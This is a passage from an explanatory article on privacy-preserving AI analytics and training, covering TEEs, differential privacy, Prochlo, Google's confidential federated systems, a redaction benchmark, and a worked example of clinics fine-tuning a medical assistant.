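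Ge and colleagues also designed a faster system, which added only 4 to 15 per cent to DP-SGD's running time on the language tasks. An ordinary GPU calculates the gradients, while the TEE generates the noise and secretly rechecks about one step in ten. If the provider cheated on 50 steps, the TEE would have a 99.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of catching it. In their tests, cheating less often than that barely improved the model. In the worst case, though, a provider that aimed a few false steps at one person could multiply that person's ε by hundreds. The system also does not hide the queries, because the raw data stays on the ordinary GPU.

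### Prochlo: hiding reports in a crowd

*Prochlo* (Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google engineers combined several of these protections in a system for collecting statistics about software use. They wanted to overcome the limits of RAPPOR, Google's earlier system, in which each browser added its own noise. With a billion RAPPOR reports, the noise could hide something that a million people had in common.

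Prochlo works in three stages:

1. **Encode.** The user's device removes unneeded details, may split the data into fragments or add noise, and encrypts each report twice. It labels the report with a crowd, such as the app it concerns.
2. **Shuffle.** A server removes the outer encryption, discards IP addresses and arrival times, and mixes the reports in large batches. In the tests, it dropped about ten reports at random from each crowd and discarded any crowd with fewer than 20 left.
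3. **Analyse.** Another server removes the inner encryption and studies the remaining reports.

With these settings, the list of crowds and their sizes satisfies DP with ε = 2.25 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The devices can also encrypt each word with a key derived from that word and attach one piece of the key. The analyst can reconstruct the key only after 20 devices have sent the same word, so a rare name stays encrypted unless the analyst guesses it.

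To let one company run both servers, Bittau and colleagues put the shuffling in an Intel SGX enclave. The enclave had only 92 megabytes of private memory, so it had to keep moving encrypted reports in and out, and the operator could have tracked the reports by watching those movements. To prevent this, they designed a shuffling method that hides the new order. It took 12 minutes to shuffle 10 million reports and 4.1 hours to shuffle 200 million.

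In one test, RAPPOR recovered less than 5 per cent as many different words from online discussions as Prochlo did. Another test involved predicting the next YouTube video a person would watch. The encoder cut each viewing history into separate runs of three videos, so the analyst couldn't reassemble anyone's history. A model trained on these runs was about 90 per cent as accurate as one trained on full histories. These tests used ordinary shuffling outside the enclave, so they don't measure the speed of the complete system.

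Three-item fragments work for videos because the last few views are good predictors of the next one, but they would not work for a chatbot. If the pharmacist's device sent "starting lithium in" and "my hands shake" as unconnected reports, the model couldn't learn that one might explain the other.

### Private statistics about AI use

Google later built a system that can process whole texts. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe how it lets a company learn what people do with its AI tools without reading their data. It builds on a design from *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024). The data moves through it as follows:

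1. The user's device obtains an encryption key from a key service that runs in a TEE. It checks that a public log lists the service's software.
2. The device encrypts its data and attaches an access policy, which names the programs that may process the data and sets ε and δ. The policy must also be in the public log.
3. The key service gives the decryption key only to TEEs running those programs. It also keeps a record of which data the company has already used, so the company can't repeat an analysis to get fresh noise.
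4. Inside a TEE, one of Google's Gemma language models reads each upload separately and sorts it, for example by topic. The software resets the model after every upload.
5. The program counts the results, adds noise and releases the totals.

Google has used this to find out which topics people record with its Recorder app. The company can choose the question it puts to Gemma and could ask whether an upload mentions Kari Nilsen, but the noise in the total would hide whether any single upload did.

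The guarantee is central DP for each upload, so someone who sends several uploads gets weaker protection. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker doesn't collude with the company running the system, and their system doesn't yet protect against side channels such as timing and memory access.

Noise is necessary even for a result that seems harmless. The system sometimes has to estimate how many categories a typical upload belongs to. Suppose Alice's upload belongs either to "normal" alone or to both "normal" and "embarrassing". An operator could surround it with 99 fake uploads, chosen so that Alice's falls exactly at the percentile the system reports. Without noise, the reported number would reveal whether her upload belongs to "embarrassing".

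Meta has deployed a similar system, which produces anonymised totals inside SGX enclaves, according to *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024).

### Training Google's keyboard

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extends Google's system from computing statistics to training models for Gboard, the company's Android keyboard. Phones previously computed gradients and sent them to Google. Now each phone uploads its encrypted training data once, and TEEs on Google's servers do the training.

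The access policy contains the full training program, so outsiders can check how it adds noise. The program uses a method related to DP-SGD that coordinates the noise across updates so that some of it cancels out. If a run fails, the key service allows it to resume only from a point after the last released result. For example, a program that releases a model every ten rounds and fails in round 206 can restart only from round 200 or later.

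Google tested an English model on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed and the rate at which people changed the keyboard's suggestions stayed about the same as with the previous model. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

Daly and colleagues also report a privacy budget three times smaller, 0.215 instead of 0.641. These figures use another measure, ρ, which converts to ε by a standard formula:

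ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

The improvement is smaller on the more familiar scale, where ε falls from about 8.3 to 4.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The improvement comes largely from better scheduling. Because all the data is already on the servers, the program can use each phone's data equally often and space those uses far apart. In one comparison over 5,000 rounds, it used each phone's data at most three times, compared with up to eight under the old system.

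This is the closest deployed example of private training inside a TEE, but it doesn't show the overhead of the protection compared with an ordinary cloud. The old system was slow because it depended on phones that were charging and connected to Wi-Fi. The models also had at most 10 million weights and were trained without GPUs. A LoRA adapter can be that small, but training it also requires running the frozen model, which usually has billions of weights. Google can still see which encrypted uploads each round uses. Hiding this would allow a stronger privacy guarantee with the same amount of noise.

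### Eight ways to protect a request

*LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) compared eight techniques for protecting requests to a cloud language model: answering on the user's device, replacing details with placeholders, rephrasing, TEEs, split processing, homomorphic encryption, dividing the data among several servers, and random word replacement. It fully tested only local answering, placeholders, rephrasing and word replacement. For most of the others, it used simplified stand-ins with simulated timings.

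The test used 1,300 prompts generated from templates, with 4,014 sensitive details marked in them. The table shows the percentage of these details that reached the cloud, either whole or as a fragment of at least four characters.

| Protection | Personal details | Passwords and keys | Indirect descriptions of people | Company code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | 15.3 | 31.8 | 95.0 | 58.5 |
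| Placeholders and rephrasing | 13.9 | 31.6 | 94.1 | 55.8 |
| Placeholders and random word replacement (ε = 4) | 17.6 | 30.3 | 95.0 | 51.7 |
| Local answers where possible, otherwise placeholders and rephrasing | 0.6 | 6.4 | 43.6 | 31.3 |

The last combination did best mainly because it sent far less to the cloud. The local model answered 94 per cent of the prompts containing personal details. Random word replacement added little because it changed only about 2 per cent of eligible words, and these were rarely the ones the detector had missed.

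Indirect descriptions, such as a finance chief whose wife works for a competitor, were the hardest to protect. A small language model compared 20 of these texts with the originals and classified 95 per cent as still identifying the same person after placeholders were inserted, and all of them after rephrasing. Agyemang and colleagues recommend a TEE for such text.

The 0.6 per cent figure doesn't apply to training because it depends on answering some queries locally, and the provider can't train on queries that never reach the cloud. Leaving those queries out of a training file would have removed 472 of the 500 prompts with personal details. The 13.9 per cent figure is a better guide, since the software has to find the same details whether the cloud model answers the text or trains on it. Even that figure may be too optimistic, because the study tested each request separately, while a training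 file may contain several queries that an attacker can link to one person.

### A clinic network with 100,000 patient queries

Suppose a network of clinics wants to fine-tune an assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The network has 100,000 past queries, with answers from its staff, from 40,000 patients who each sent at most four. The cloud provider is honest but curious, and patients will use the finished assistant directly.

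The clinics choose an open model with eight billion weights and train a LoRA adapter on it, using three passes through the file. If a query and its answer average 300 tokens, the three passes process 90 million tokens. At roughly six calculations per weight per token, training without protection would take about three hours on one H100.

| Option | What the provider learns | What other patients might extract | Result for the clinics |
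|---|---|---|---|
| Desensitising alone | Illnesses, circumstances and some missed names | The same details, if the model memorised them | A useful assistant, with weak protection |
| Local noise | Less, though often still the subject | Parts of the altered queries | Unreliable medical answers |
| Hashes | Topics, and perhaps some words | Possibly whether a query was in the data | A topic sorter instead of an assistant |
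| TEE | Little, unless someone breaks the hardware or software | Any query the model memorised | A useful assistant, with no added noise |
| TEE with DP-SGD | Little, with the same exceptions | Little from any one query, if ε is small | Unknown accuracy, probably worst on rare problems |

**Desensitising alone.** If the file contains 20,000 names and the software finds 99 per cent of them, the other 200 reach the provider. Staff could check for missed names by reading 2,000 random queries, which would take 33 hours at a minute each. If they found none, they could be 95 per cent confident that at most about 150 of the 100,000 queries still contained a name. They still wouldn't know how many patients someone could identify from their illness, job and town.

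**Local noise.** Word replacement and letter scrambling both leave errors in the text, and a medical assistant shouldn't learn from them.

**Hashes.** The clinics could upload noisy bucket counts, but these would give them only a tool that sends incoming questions to the right department.

The slowdown from a TEE is acceptable for a job this small. Even the 48 per cent slowdown that Verma and Drean measured for LoRA on a larger machine would add less than an hour and a half, and the job would still fit within Phala's $74 minimum. The staff time needed to set up the system and check the training program would cost far more. Even with a TEE, a patient could still get the assistant to repeat someone else's query.

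**A TEE with DP-SGD.** This combination addresses that danger. If training gives each query ε = 2, a patient with four queries gets only ε = 8, which protects their exact words better than it hides their presence in the file. The clinics can't predict how much accuracy they would lose, so they would have to train the model with and without noise and compare the answers, keeping the version trained without noise inside the TEE.

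On these assumptions, the clinics should remove names and account numbers, leave the medical details intact, and train with differentially private SGD (DP-SGD) in a trusted execution environment. If the assistant's answers are too poor, they could train without DP-SGD's noise and restrict the assistant to clinicians who are already allowed to read the records. None of these options protects patients from the clinics, which hold the original queries.

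The assistant must also run in a TEE after training, or the provider will see every new question. In the H100 tests by Wang and colleagues at Mozilla Anonym, confidential mode lengthened the wait for the first word by 22 per cent for a model with seven billion weights and by 28 per cent for one with 30 billion.

### Training locally or on encrypted data

The clinics could avoid the provider by training on their own machines. Ge and colleagues used one workstation card, an RTX PRO 6000, to train RoBERTa-large, a model with about 355 million weights. One pass with DP-SGD through a public collection of about 364,000 question pairs took 29 minutes. The clinics' model is more than 20 times larger, but the card has enough memory to train a LoRA adapter for it. Verda rents the same card in confidential mode for $2.78 an hour, so if one cost $10,000 to buy, it would pay for itself after about 150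 days of continuous use, before electricity and staff. The clinics would also have to secure the machine and could use only models they can download. In tests on invented business tasks, *SplitAgent* (She, 2026) reports 69 per cent accuracy for fully local processing, at a third of the cloud's cost, and 93 per cent for the cloud. Fine-tuning a local model for one job might narrow the accuracy gap.

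Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, would let the clinics use the cloud without trusting its hardware, but it is far too slow. According to Agyemang and colleagues, it takes 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as normal to answer queries with models above 100 million weights. If training slowed down by the same factor, the three-hour job would take between 3.4 and 34 years on one H100, which would cost roughly $92,000 to $924,000 to rent. They expect the method to become practical for answering queries with a seven-billion-weight model in five to ten years. Secure multi-party computation, which splits the data among servers so that none of them can read it alone, is 100 to 1,000 times slower than normal. With that method, the job would take between 12 days and four months, and the clinics would need several server operators that they trust not to pool their shares.
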